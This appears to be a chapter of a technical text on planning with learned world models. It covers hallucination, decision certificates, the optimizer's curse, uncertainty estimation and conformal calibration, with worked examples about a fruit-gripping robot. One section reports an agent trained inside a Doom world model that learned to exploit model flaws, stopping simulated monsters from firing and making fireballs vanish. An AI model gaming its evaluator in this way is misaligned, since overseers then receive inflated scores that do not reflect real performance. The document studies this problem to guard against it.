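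They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by where each arises. A perceptual hallucination is present before the model predicts anything, as when the model encodes an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the walls of a maze from its training data. In an action-marginalised hallucination, the model ignores the action and predicts a plausible average future, as in Nam and colleagues' experiments. In a scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

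Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that don't require knowing the true outcome. The first is how much the predicted code changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation. The third is how much predictions disagree when they are repeated with different random noise. They divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, since busy scenes raise all three.

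On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with rollout quality was about 0.8 in magnitude. The signals ranked a case of ignored actions above a sound case 87 to 89 percent of the time, and a diverging scene above a sound one 92 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the amount of motion alone achieved 80 and 93 percent, respectively. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as diverging if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame, and that baseline is hard to beat in a nearly still scene. Dividing by motion may therefore explain part of the signals' success.

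Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. Their evidence is suggestive but doesn't fully establish this. On four tasks they mapped, the warning signals were strongest where data were sparse. But the number of training frames for a task, a crude measure of coverage, predicted either failure little better than chance. Experiments that changed the data are more persuasive. When Hansen and Wang gave every task equal weight in further training, instead of favouring tasks with long recordings, the model responded more to actions and its rollouts became more accurate.

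They then added 50 recorded attempts at each of the ten unfamiliar tasks and used the model for planning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.28 without the new data, 0.33 with attempts chosen because a warning signal was high, 0.36 with attempts by experts or by people playing freely, and 0.23 with random actions. Each score comes from only three trials per task, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that it matters which missing situations the new data cover. Hansen and Wang note that their findings may not apply to much larger models or to real robots.

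### A certificate for decisions

A planner can tolerate gaps in coverage that don't affect its choice. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, present a method called CURE that tries to identify the decisions for which a model is good enough. Its central part is a certificate, a computed bound which, if its assumptions hold, guarantees something about a stated use of the model. For each fixed action b, the certificate compares the planner with a rule that always takes b:

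C(b) = (predicted gain over b) − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖.

The predicted gain is how much better the planner does than b, according to the model. ε is the model's typical error in predicting results, excluding any error shared by all actions, which can't change their order. The last factor measures lack of coverage. The weight α_π of an action is the probability that the planner takes it divided by the probability that the behaviour policy (whatever chose the recorded actions) took it. α_b is the same ratio for the rule that always takes b, and the double bars mean the root mean square over the records.

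The fruit robot shows how the formula works. Only 5 percent of the recorded grips were fast, so a planner that always grips fast has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 on fast grips and 0 on slow ones. The rule "always slow" has a weight of 1/0.95, about 1.05, on slow grips and 0 on fast ones. The coverage factor is

√(0.05 × 20² + 0.95 × 1.05²) ≈ 4.6.

The predicted gain is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the certificate is positive only if the model's error ε is below about 0.011. If the operators had used both speeds equally often, the factor would be 2 and the limit on ε would be 0.025. If only one grip in 200 had been fast, the factor would be about 14 and the limit about 0.0035.

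CURE certifies a model when C(b) is above a small negative tolerance for every b, so no fixed action should beat the planner by more than the size of that tolerance. A version for single situations certifies individual decisions. If the certificate fails, CURE can give rare actions more weight in training or collect new recordings where coverage is missing. It uses extra rollouts only for well-covered actions that the model can't yet tell apart.

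Kim and colleagues tested the method most fully in a simulation of Language-Table, where a robot pushes a block towards a target. They measured regret, or how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. The best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The 22 percent of decisions that the certificate passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

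Image quality did not help identify which decisions to trust. When Kim and colleagues instead trusted the 22 percent of decisions with the most accurate images, by a standard pixel measure, those decisions had higher regret (0.49) than the others (0.26). Within any single model's decisions, this measure had almost no correlation with regret.

Extra simulation helped only where the data provided some coverage. With 5 percent of recordings departing from a default action, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of one model from 0.39 to 0.18. With 0.5 percent, the standard model's regret stayed at about 0.75 no matter how many more candidates the planner considered. Averaging 16 rollouts per action instead of one didn't solve the problem either, because all the rollouts shared the model's systematic error.

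At the lowest coverage, 300 new recordings aimed at gaps in the data reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 from the old behaviour policy reduced it only to 0.38. Spreading the recordings evenly over all actions did almost as well as targeting the gaps, because nearly every action lacked data.

The table shows the average regret that Kim and colleagues reported over four sets of tasks, at three levels of coverage. The percentages are the share of recordings that departed from the default action.

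| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| More weight on rare actions | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New recordings at the lowest coverage | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| CURE, choosing among these | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

### What the certificate assumes

The certificate is only as reliable as its estimates of model error and coverage, which both come from the recorded data. Its guarantee for a single decision applies only to comparisons with actions that the data cover well enough, so a much better action that nobody tried may go unnoticed. Low average regret also doesn't rule out a rare disaster. The evidence from real robot videos is weaker than the evidence from simulation because nobody could carry out the alternative actions, so Kim and colleagues had to score them with a separate model.

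The most important assumption is that no hidden cause influenced both the recorded choices and their results. Kim and colleagues list it among the standard conditions for interpreting recorded frequencies as effects of actions. Their main experiments don't show what happens when the assumption is false, because they vary coverage rather than hidden causes.

The fruit robot's model overstates the success of fast grips by 0.25. With the true error in the formula, ε would be 0.125 and the certificate about −0.52, so the decision to grip everything fast would clearly fail. But CURE estimates the error from held-out records, in which the operators also used fast grips only on dry fruit. With enough records, the estimated error approaches zero, the certificate approaches 0.05, and the decision passes. Because it passes, the method requires no new recordings, and nobody makes the random fast grips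 that would expose the mistake.

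## Choosing among plans by their simulated outcomes

A planner simulates many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. That plan may rank first because it is good or because its predicted outcome is too favorable, so its rollout is weaker evidence for the prediction than it would be if the plan had not been picked this way. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option tends to be overrated even when the predictions are right on average.

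### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose that ten packing plans would each fill 60 crates an hour. The model's prediction for each plan is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 2 crates. A plan chosen before seeing the predictions will, on average, do as well as predicted. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, and since all ten are equally good, that is the plan with the most favorable error.

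If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, each one has a 93.3 percent chance of being below 1.5 standard deviations. The chance that all ten are below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half, so the largest error exceeds 1.5 standard deviations half the time. Its average is 1.54. The planner will therefore expect about 63 crates an hour and get 60. For the average of the largest of n such errors, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

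(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This is 2.5 standard deviations for 100 plans and 4.9 for a million. With 100 plans, the planner predicts 65 crates but still gets 60.

The plans don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan that is really best, and write V for a plan's true value and V̂ for its predicted value. Then

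V̂(c) − V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest prediction. The predictions don't affect which plan is really best, so the last difference averages zero. Therefore the first difference, which is how much the planner overrates its choice, averages zero or more.

Clear differences between plans reduce the tendency to overrate the chosen one, but this bias shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the bias for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overrates the chosen one by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When the gap is two standard deviations, the decision maker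 picks the best option 92 percent of the time and overrates the chosen one by an average of 0.21.

Errors that all plans share don't add to the bias, because they don't affect which plan is chosen. Running more rollouts doesn't remove the bias, because the model's error for a given plan stays the same in every run.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose that the true values of packing plans vary around 60 crates with a standard deviation of 2. If a prediction V̂ has an error with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the plan's true value is

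60 + (V̂ − 60) · 2²/(2² + σ²).

A plan with a prediction of 65 and an error of 4 then has an estimate of 61. A plan with a prediction of 63 and an error of 1 has an estimate of 62.4, so the planner should prefer it. If the prior and the error sizes are right, choosing by these estimates removes the bias. But Ben-Haim asks where the distributions come from. For a learned world model, someone would have to know how wrong the model tends to be about each plan, including plans unlike anything in the records.

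### Why a good average record doesn't cover the chosen plan

Suppose a model accurately predicts the results of 99 percent of plans but wrongly predicts spectacular results for the other 1 percent. An engineer who tests it on random plans will find it 99 percent accurate. But a planner that chooses the plan with the best predicted result from 100 random candidates has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one mispredicted plan, and whenever it does, it picks one. The model's predictions will therefore be wrong for 63 percent of the plans that the robot carries out.

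A reliabilist would assess the whole procedure of simulating candidate plans and picking the one with the best simulated outcome. This procedure can be much less reliable than the model itself, and its reliability depends on how many candidates the planner compares. With ten candidates instead of 100, the planner would pick a bad plan only about 10 percent of the time. A model's good record with a planner that compares few candidates is therefore poor evidence of how it would do with one that compares many.

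More search can still lead to better choices, even when it further inflates the forecast for the chosen plan. In Kim and colleagues' block-pushing experiments, considering 128 actions instead of 16 roughly halved one model's regret where the records gave some coverage.

### An agent that put out simulated fireballs

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or training procedure finds an action that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. The best-known case comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

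Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a world model to predict a compressed version of the next image and whether the player would die. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent learned tricks that would be impossible in the real game. During some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could make the fireball vanish by moving in a particular way.

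The agent could exploit the model more easily because it had access to the model's internal state as well as to what a player would see. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent often succeeds by reaching situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the simulated game more or less random by changing a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. A player that moved at random survived 210 steps on average.

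| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better in the real game than random play. At the lowest temperature, the model almost never produced its less likely continuations, so the monsters didn't shoot no matter what the agent did. At higher temperatures, the fireballs moved less predictably, flaws in the model were harder to exploit, and the real score rose. But too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from, and the real score fell again.

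The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in simulation, so a rollout can also underestimate how well an agent will do. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to learn that 1.15 was the better choice, because simulated scores were highest at 0.10.

### Pessimism and its costs

Other remedies make the planner's score worse wherever the model may be wrong. MOPO, a method from 2020, replaces the predicted reward r̂ for each step with

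r̂ − λu,

where u is an estimate of the model's error for that situation and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, trains several networks and labels a situation and action as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. A rollout that reaches an unknown combination stops there with a large penalty. If the estimates of error are good enough, the simulated return becomes a cautious figure that the real return should at least match, and an untested plan can no longer win just because the model is wrong about it.

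For the fruit robot, we could use the standard error of each recorded success rate as u. It is about 2.2 percentage points for fast grips, because the records contain so few of them, and 0.7 for slow ones. The robot then switches from fast to slow once λ exceeds about 3.4. Switching is the right choice, since always gripping fast would really succeed only 70 percent of the time, but the robot makes it by luck. The penalty reflects the small number of fast grips, not the operators' habit of using them only on dry fruit. If the records held 1,900 fast grips, all of dry fruit, the penalty would be smaller for fast grips than for slow ones, and the robot would grip everything fast whatever the value of λ.

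Even when the error estimates are good, a pessimistic planner passes over untried actions that would have worked well, and if it never tries them, the records still won't cover them. Somebody also has to choose λ or the threshold, and judging whether a setting is too cautious takes real trials or further assumptions. An overseer can't read the penalised return as a forecast, because the designers have deliberately lowered it.

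The planner may also exploit the error estimates. Among many candidate plans, it will tend to favour those whose error estimate u is too small, just as it favoured those whose r̂ was too large.

### Good choices from wrong predictions

The optimizer's curse affects the forecast for the chosen plan more than the choice itself. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, independent and have the same variance for every plan, and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest prediction is still the best choice, however inflated that prediction is. A planner can therefore have good reason to act on a rollout even when an overseer has little reason to believe the outcome it predicts.

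A model can even be wrong about most of what will happen and still rank plans perfectly. Let V(s′) be the expected return from situation s′ onward under some policy. A model is value-equivalent to the world for that policy if, for every situation s and action a,

r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r̂ and P̂ are the model's rewards and probabilities, r and P are the true ones, and the sums run over the possible next situations. The two sides can match even if P̂ and P are very different, for instance if the model confuses only situations from which the policy would earn the same return.

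MuZero, a game-playing system, plans with a model that predicts only rewards, values and moves. Such a model can leave out facts that don't affect those predictions, but a fact that makes no difference under one policy can matter a great deal under another. Suppose a robot always grips slowly and succeeds 90 percent of the time with both wet and dry fruit. A model that treats wet and dry fruit as the same will predict that policy's return exactly. But fast grips nearly always succeed with dry fruit and fail more than half the time with wet fruit, so a planner that uses this model to evaluate fast grips can't tell when they are likely to succeed.

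MuZero learns values from its own games, so its training best supports predictions about its usual style of play and gives much weaker support to those about a very different strategy. Its search limits the harm by spending most of its simulations on moves to which its policy already assigns high probability. Unlike a planner restricted to old records, MuZero also keeps playing during training, so if a model error leads to a bad move, the result provides data to correct the model.

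A very accurate model can still rank plans wrongly. Zhu and colleagues show this in *Dual-Frontier* with two actions that are almost equally good. One succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the other succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and the model predicts 50.5 percent, that error of one percentage point reverses their order. A planner may be able to tolerate this mistake, because choosing the worse action lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point.

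### Steering a robot by ranking alone

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system designed to choose actions by ranking their predicted outcomes. A pretrained policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the policy proposes five sequences of ten actions, and the system adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. A world model predicts the images that would follow each of the 13 candidates. A second model scores how much progress the predicted images show towards completing the instruction, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score.

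The scores need to rank the candidate plans well, but they don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. To test the ranking, Cui and colleagues scored short clips of real robots and rollouts of the same actions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66 and a rank correlation of 0.69. If both sets were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that they put two randomly chosen clips in the same order about 73 percent of the time. Candidates that start from the same scene may be harder to separate than random clips. The correlation also doesn't measure whether a high score on a real clip goes with success at the task.

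The robot trials provide more direct evidence. Cui and colleagues asked a robot to pick up four kinds of unfamiliar object and put them in a container, with 20 trials for each kind. The original policy succeeded in 23.75 percent of trials and the full system in 66.25 percent. When the system chose at random from the same 13 candidates it would otherwise have ranked, it never succeeded, so the improvement came from the ranking and not just from having more options. When it ranked only the policy's own five proposals, it succeeded in 42.5 percent of trials.

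These results support the claim that the highest-ranked candidate is usually better than what the policy would have done alone, but not that the robot will succeed, since it still failed in a third of the trials. In some failures, no candidate made progress. In others, different outcomes looked alike from the single camera, and the scoring model ranked the worse one higher. The robot could often recover from a poor choice because it chose again after a few movements.

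### Why failures don't show what went wrong

When a plan fails, engineers have to decide whether to improve the planner or the world model. Zhu and colleagues split the total loss into two parts. The planner's part is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, and the model's part is the difference a perfect model would make. They prove that it may be impossible to separate the two parts from a record of failures, however long.

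The proof uses three actions, which we can think of as ways for a robot to lift a crate: pinching, scooping and suction. The robot's model predicts that all three will fail. Its planner compares only pinching and scooping, and chooses pinching if they tie. In reality, pinching always fails and suction always works, and nobody has tried scooping.

If scooping works, the whole loss is due to the model, because the same planner with a correct model would have scooped. If scooping fails, a correct model would have changed nothing, and the loss is due to the planner, whose options don't include suction. In both cases the records show only pinching, which failed every time, and the model's predictions about it were correct. Scooping may also work some of the time, in which case the model and the planner each account for part of the loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating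 the planner's share from these records, the average error in the worst case is at least half the total loss.

Trying the untested action repeatedly resolves the question. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in what one untested action would do. Their method assigned responsibility correctly about half the time when it had no tests of that action, which is no better than chance, and every time when it had enough tests.

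### Accepting a plan only if its advantage exceeds the error

Since the cause of a failure may be impossible to identify, Zhu and colleagues propose asking a narrower question before the planner acts: is there enough evidence that this plan is better than a stated alternative? The alternative, or reference, might be the policy already in use. Their rule calculates

T = S − B − ξ

and accepts the new plan only if T is above zero. S is the plan's average advantage over the reference in the rollouts. B is an upper bound on how far the model's errors could distort that comparison, and ξ allows for the limited number of rollouts. If the advantage is larger than ξ but not larger than B and ξ together, the plan is promising and the next step is to gather real evidence about the model. If it isn't even larger than ξ, the rule leaves the plan aside. Failing to pass doesn't mean that the plan is bad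 or the model wrong.

Take a task of ten steps with a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The model predicts a return of 9.5 for the new plan and 9.0 for the reference, so S is 0.5. If e is the largest one-step error in total variation distance, the simulation lemma limits the error in each return to 45e. The two errors could point in opposite directions, so B is 90e. Suppose that ξ is 0.1, which takes about 60,000 rollouts of each plan under the sampling bound in the paper, at 95 percent confidence. Then

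- with e = 0.001, T = 0.5 − 0.09 − 0.1 = 0.31, and the rule accepts the plan;
- with e = 0.01, T = 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.5, and the rule calls for more evidence.

The rule accepts the plan only if e is below about 0.0044. Showing that the error is this small can take a lot of real data. In a world with two situations and two actions, Zhu and colleagues' formula for such an audit requires about 180,000 real trials of each action in each situation, again at 95 percent confidence, and that is enough only if the model matches the observed frequencies exactly.

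Trying both plans in reality can take much less data. If the new plan's average advantage in real runs is also 0.5, a similar bound needs about 2,400 runs of each plan to show that the new one is better. But those runs cover only the two plans, whereas an audit of the model can support any number of later comparisons as long as the world stays the same. In a small simulated example with 200 later comparisons, Zhu and colleagues needed 664 real observations for one shared audit and 350,400 for separate audits. They also prove that the data needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as much.

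A plan that passes may still change when the planner replans after the next observation. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by checking each action separately. At every step, they compare following the reference policy immediately with taking the new action first and then following the reference policy. The agent takes the new action only if it passes this comparison, and otherwise follows the reference policy. They prove that if the error bounds hold in every situation, the resulting behaviour has an expected return at least as high as the reference policy's.

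In simulated worlds with 16 situations and four actions, accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.1 percent of 11,520 cases. A version of the rule cut this to 0.3 percent. When data were scarce, the strictest certificates sometimes accepted no plans, which is safe but doesn't help the planner.

### Results with software tools

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that call software tools. The main test, BFCL v4, checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, first produced a call. Qwen-AgentWorld, the language-based world model, then proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. All the methods received the same proposals and differed only in when they accepted them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly on BFCL v4 and two similar tests.

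| Method | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the world model | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Always accept its revision | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Accept if the predicted advantage is positive | 65.4 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Accept if the advantage exceeds both error allowances | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

On BFCL v4, following the world model every time made most of the agent's correct calls wrong. Accepting only revisions with a positive predicted advantage avoided most of this damage but still did worse than ignoring the world model. The full rule accepted 56 percent of the revisions and beat both. Accepting revisions whenever the world model's reported confidence was high raised success to only 35.1 percent, so that confidence poorly predicted which revisions would help.

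Removing the allowance for model error lowered the rule's score on BFCL v4 to 69.8 percent, almost the same as the score without any world model. Removing the allowance for limited sampling instead lowered it only to 76.4 percent.

In these tests, Zhu and colleagues set B by conformal calibration. They set aside 20 percent of the tasks, compared the predicted advantages with the correct answers, and used the size of the mistakes to set B for the other 80 percent. B was therefore not a mathematical bound on the world model's one-step error. Conformal calibration needs tasks whose correct answers are already known.

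### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee only compares a plan with one reference policy, so if that policy is bad, a plan that passes may be only slightly less bad. The comparison is of average return, so a plan can pass while making a rare disaster more likely, as long as better results elsewhere offset it. The guarantee also does not cover anything the overseer cares about that the reward leaves out.

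The bound on model error also has to cover the situations the new plan would reach. Zhu and colleagues stress that a low average prediction error on old records doesn't provide such a bound, and that a certificate from one policy's data doesn't extend to actions missing from that data. Their full audit avoids this problem by testing every action in every situation, which is possible in a world with 16 situations but not for a robot that sees through a camera. The audit also no longer holds if the world changes by an unknown amount.

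Calibration doesn't require an exhaustive audit, but it assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. For the fruit robot, the calibration cases would have to include fast grips of wet fruit. Changing the planner, or having it consider more candidate plans, also changes the cases, so an old calibration may no longer apply.

Even a valid calibration can be misleading about the accepted plans. Suppose it limits harmful acceptances to 5 percent of all proposals, and the rule accepts only 10 percent of proposals. Up to half of the accepted plans could then be harmful without breaking the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues state this limitation. An overseer who sees only the accepted plans and hears that the error rate is 5 percent could be far too confident in them.

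### When the scoring rule is at fault

A planner can also fail because it scores good rollouts the wrong way. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026) studies planners that simulate a long plan, carry out only its first part and then plan again. These planners commonly score a plan by how close its last simulated state is to the goal. But the agent never carries out the plan that far, so the score depends on a state that the plan won't bring about.

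Performance recovered on two standard tasks, including the block-pushing task Push-T, when the planner scored the state at the end of the part of the plan that the agent would carry out. Scoring every step and adding up the scores largely restored performance across a wider set of tasks. Judging the world model by the original results would have meant blaming it for failures that the scoring caused.

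Better timing wasn't enough for what Vesessook and Yang call deceptive navigation, where, for example, the goal is just behind a wall but the only door is far away. If plans are scored by distance to the goal, standing against the wall would score better than heading for the door, even if every rollout is accurate. On their test with a distant door, the best method that used a single score of this kind succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. Methods that planned through intermediate waypoints, with a separate controller for the short moves between them, succeeded 78.8 to 92.7 percent of the time. Retrieving the most similar recorded example was also a strong competitor, so a high success rate on this task doesn't by itself show that the planner is making good use of its world model.

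## Measuring how uncertain a rollout is

A planner that accepts a plan only if its advantage exceeds the likely model error must estimate that error. The variation in outcomes across repeated simulations of the plan is a poor estimate because it mostly reflects something other than model error.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

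Suppose the fruit robot gets a new model that uses camera images. The model gives a fast grip a 0.70 chance of success on either a lemon or a fig, but the records contain 3,000 fast grips of lemons and only three of figs. In 1,000 simulated grips of either fruit, about 700 will succeed. The variation between these rollouts comes from the model's 0.70 probability, so it doesn't show how much evidence supports that probability.

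In practice, a network's predictions can become more scattered where it has little training data, so the spread of its samples sometimes hints at that lack. Hansen and Wang found that the spread of a single model's samples was among the signals that tracked rollout quality. But the spread also rises when motion is hard to predict for other reasons. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a robot system that stops a rollout once this spread passes a threshold. The system stops earlier when objects move chaotically or have just collided, and more training data might not make those rollouts less variable.

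### Disagreement between models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, here meaning several models of the same thing:

1. Train, say, five networks on the same records, each from different random starting parameters.
2. Start all five from the same real situation, give them the same actions, and let each continue from its own predictions.
3. Compare the results. Where the records settle the answer, training pushes all the networks towards it. Elsewhere, their random starting points affect how they fill the gap, so they tend to disagree.

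For lemons, five networks might give success probabilities of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. For figs, they might give 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.21. Both sets average 0.70. If pᵢ is the probability from network i and p̄ is the average, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The left side is 0.21 for both fruits. The last term, which measures disagreement, is about 0.08 for figs and almost zero for lemons.

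The formula also shows that an ensemble can't detect an error its networks share. If all five networks' predictions are too high by the same amount, the differences between them don't change. Networks trained only on fast grips of dry fruit would all predict the misleading figure of about 0.95, and training 50 of them instead of five would not help.

Ensemble disagreement can rank predictions correctly by error and still greatly underestimate the size of the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) presents a five-member ensemble for a four-legged robot and reports that its disagreement closely follows the trend of the prediction error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings. Over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90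 with error, so larger disagreement usually meant larger error. But only 4.6 percent of errors were smaller than the disagreement, compared with the 68 percent expected if disagreement were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors.

This is partly because the five members share 89 percent of their parameters. The software also averages their predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all of them, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within the spread rose to 33 percent. Ensembles of three fully separate networks, tested on recordings left out of their training, reached 48 percent.

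A rollout can also drift towards states where the models agree, even as its errors grow. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied Dreamer-style models, which predict compressed codes instead of images, on four simulated movement tasks. In 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The simulated codes had apparently drifted towards regions with plenty of training data, so the ensemble's disagreement was measured there. On these tasks, those regions seemed to go with good performance, and the rollouts systematically overestimated rewards. A planner would therefore receive a high predicted return and a low uncertainty estimate for a rollout that no longer matched the robot's true motion.

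### Calibration and scoring rules

Predictions are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events assigned a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planning needs calibrated uncertainty. They added a recalibration step to a planning agent, which then matched the best previous results on a simulated running robot using half as much data.

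A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If the robot grips everything fast, a forecast of 70 percent for every grip is calibrated, but it doesn't help decide which fruit to grip slowly. A forecast that uses a moisture sensor and gives 95 percent for dry fruit and 45 percent for wet fruit is also calibrated, and far more useful.

A scoring rule can distinguish the two forecasts. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. The constant forecast scores 0.21 and the one with the sensor scores about 0.15.

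The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. If that probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and its slope, 2(p − q), is zero only at p = q. Average absolute error lacks this property. With q = 0.70, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an error of only 0.30, so the rule rewards false certainty.

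Singh found a similar flaw in the code for training the four-legged robot's model. Each network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next state. The code draws a random value from that distribution and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value y. On average the penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however random the motion is. In a test on artificial data, this training made σ about 22 times too small. Training on the likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule, got the average σ almost exactly right.

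Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, train a video model with strictly proper scoring rules and report calibrated uncertainty within the range of the training data. Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, train an ensemble to predict video frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and add a loss term that pushes the predicted variance to grow with the distance. These models did better than earlier ones on three sets of control tasks. But better control doesn't by itself show that the predicted uncertainty is accurate, and real uncertainty doesn't always grow with time. A plum rolling around a bowl is harder to locate after one second than after ten, when it has come to rest at the bottom.

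### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets its margin of error from fresh real outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the robot's model predicts how long it will take to fill a crate. The method has four steps:

1. Fix the model and collect n real cases that played no part in its training.
2. Record the size of the model's error in each case, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
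3. Choose α, the share of failures to accept, and take the error ranked k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 crates and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 seconds and the model predicts 50 seconds for the next crate, the reported range is 46 to 54 seconds.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it ranks among the lowest 90, and therefore falls within the margin, is 90 percent (or more, if there are ties). This holds for any model, but an inaccurate model gets a wide margin, and a bias shared by every member of an ensemble also widens it.

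The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration cases and new cases like them. One set of 99 crates may give coverage above or below 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If oranges and plums are equally common, the margin may also cover every crate of oranges but only 80 percent of the crates of plums. Zhu and colleagues let the margin vary from case to case by subtracting an uncertainty score from each error before ranking and adding it back for the new case. This can make the margins more useful, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

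The method needs more calibration cases when the allowed failure rate, α, is lower. At α = 0.1, it needs at least nine, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of cases, n, so no finite margin exists. At α = 0.001, it needs at least 999.

### When the planner chooses the cases

A planner tends to pick plans that the model overrates, so the plans it picks aren't exchangeable with plans in general. If a margin covers the model's overestimate for 90 percent of plans, it covers the overestimate for the best-looking of ten equally good plans with independent errors only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

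One repair is to calibrate on plans the planner has chosen. Engineers carry out 99 of its choices, record the errors, and use them to set the margin, which applies to later choices as long as the planner and the mix of tasks stay the same. Another is to divide α by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a 90 percent guarantee for whichever plan the planner chooses requires α = 0.001 for each candidate, and therefore at least 999 calibration cases. The candidates must also be like the calibration cases.

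A new policy can make a model's error margins unreliable even without a search for the highest prediction. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) used 192 single-step predictions about a real robot arm and varied how often large movements appeared, which the model predicted less accurately. When they calibrated the margins mostly on small movements and tested them mostly on large ones, coverage fell from the intended 90 percent to 55.0 percent, even though the model and the arm stayed the same.

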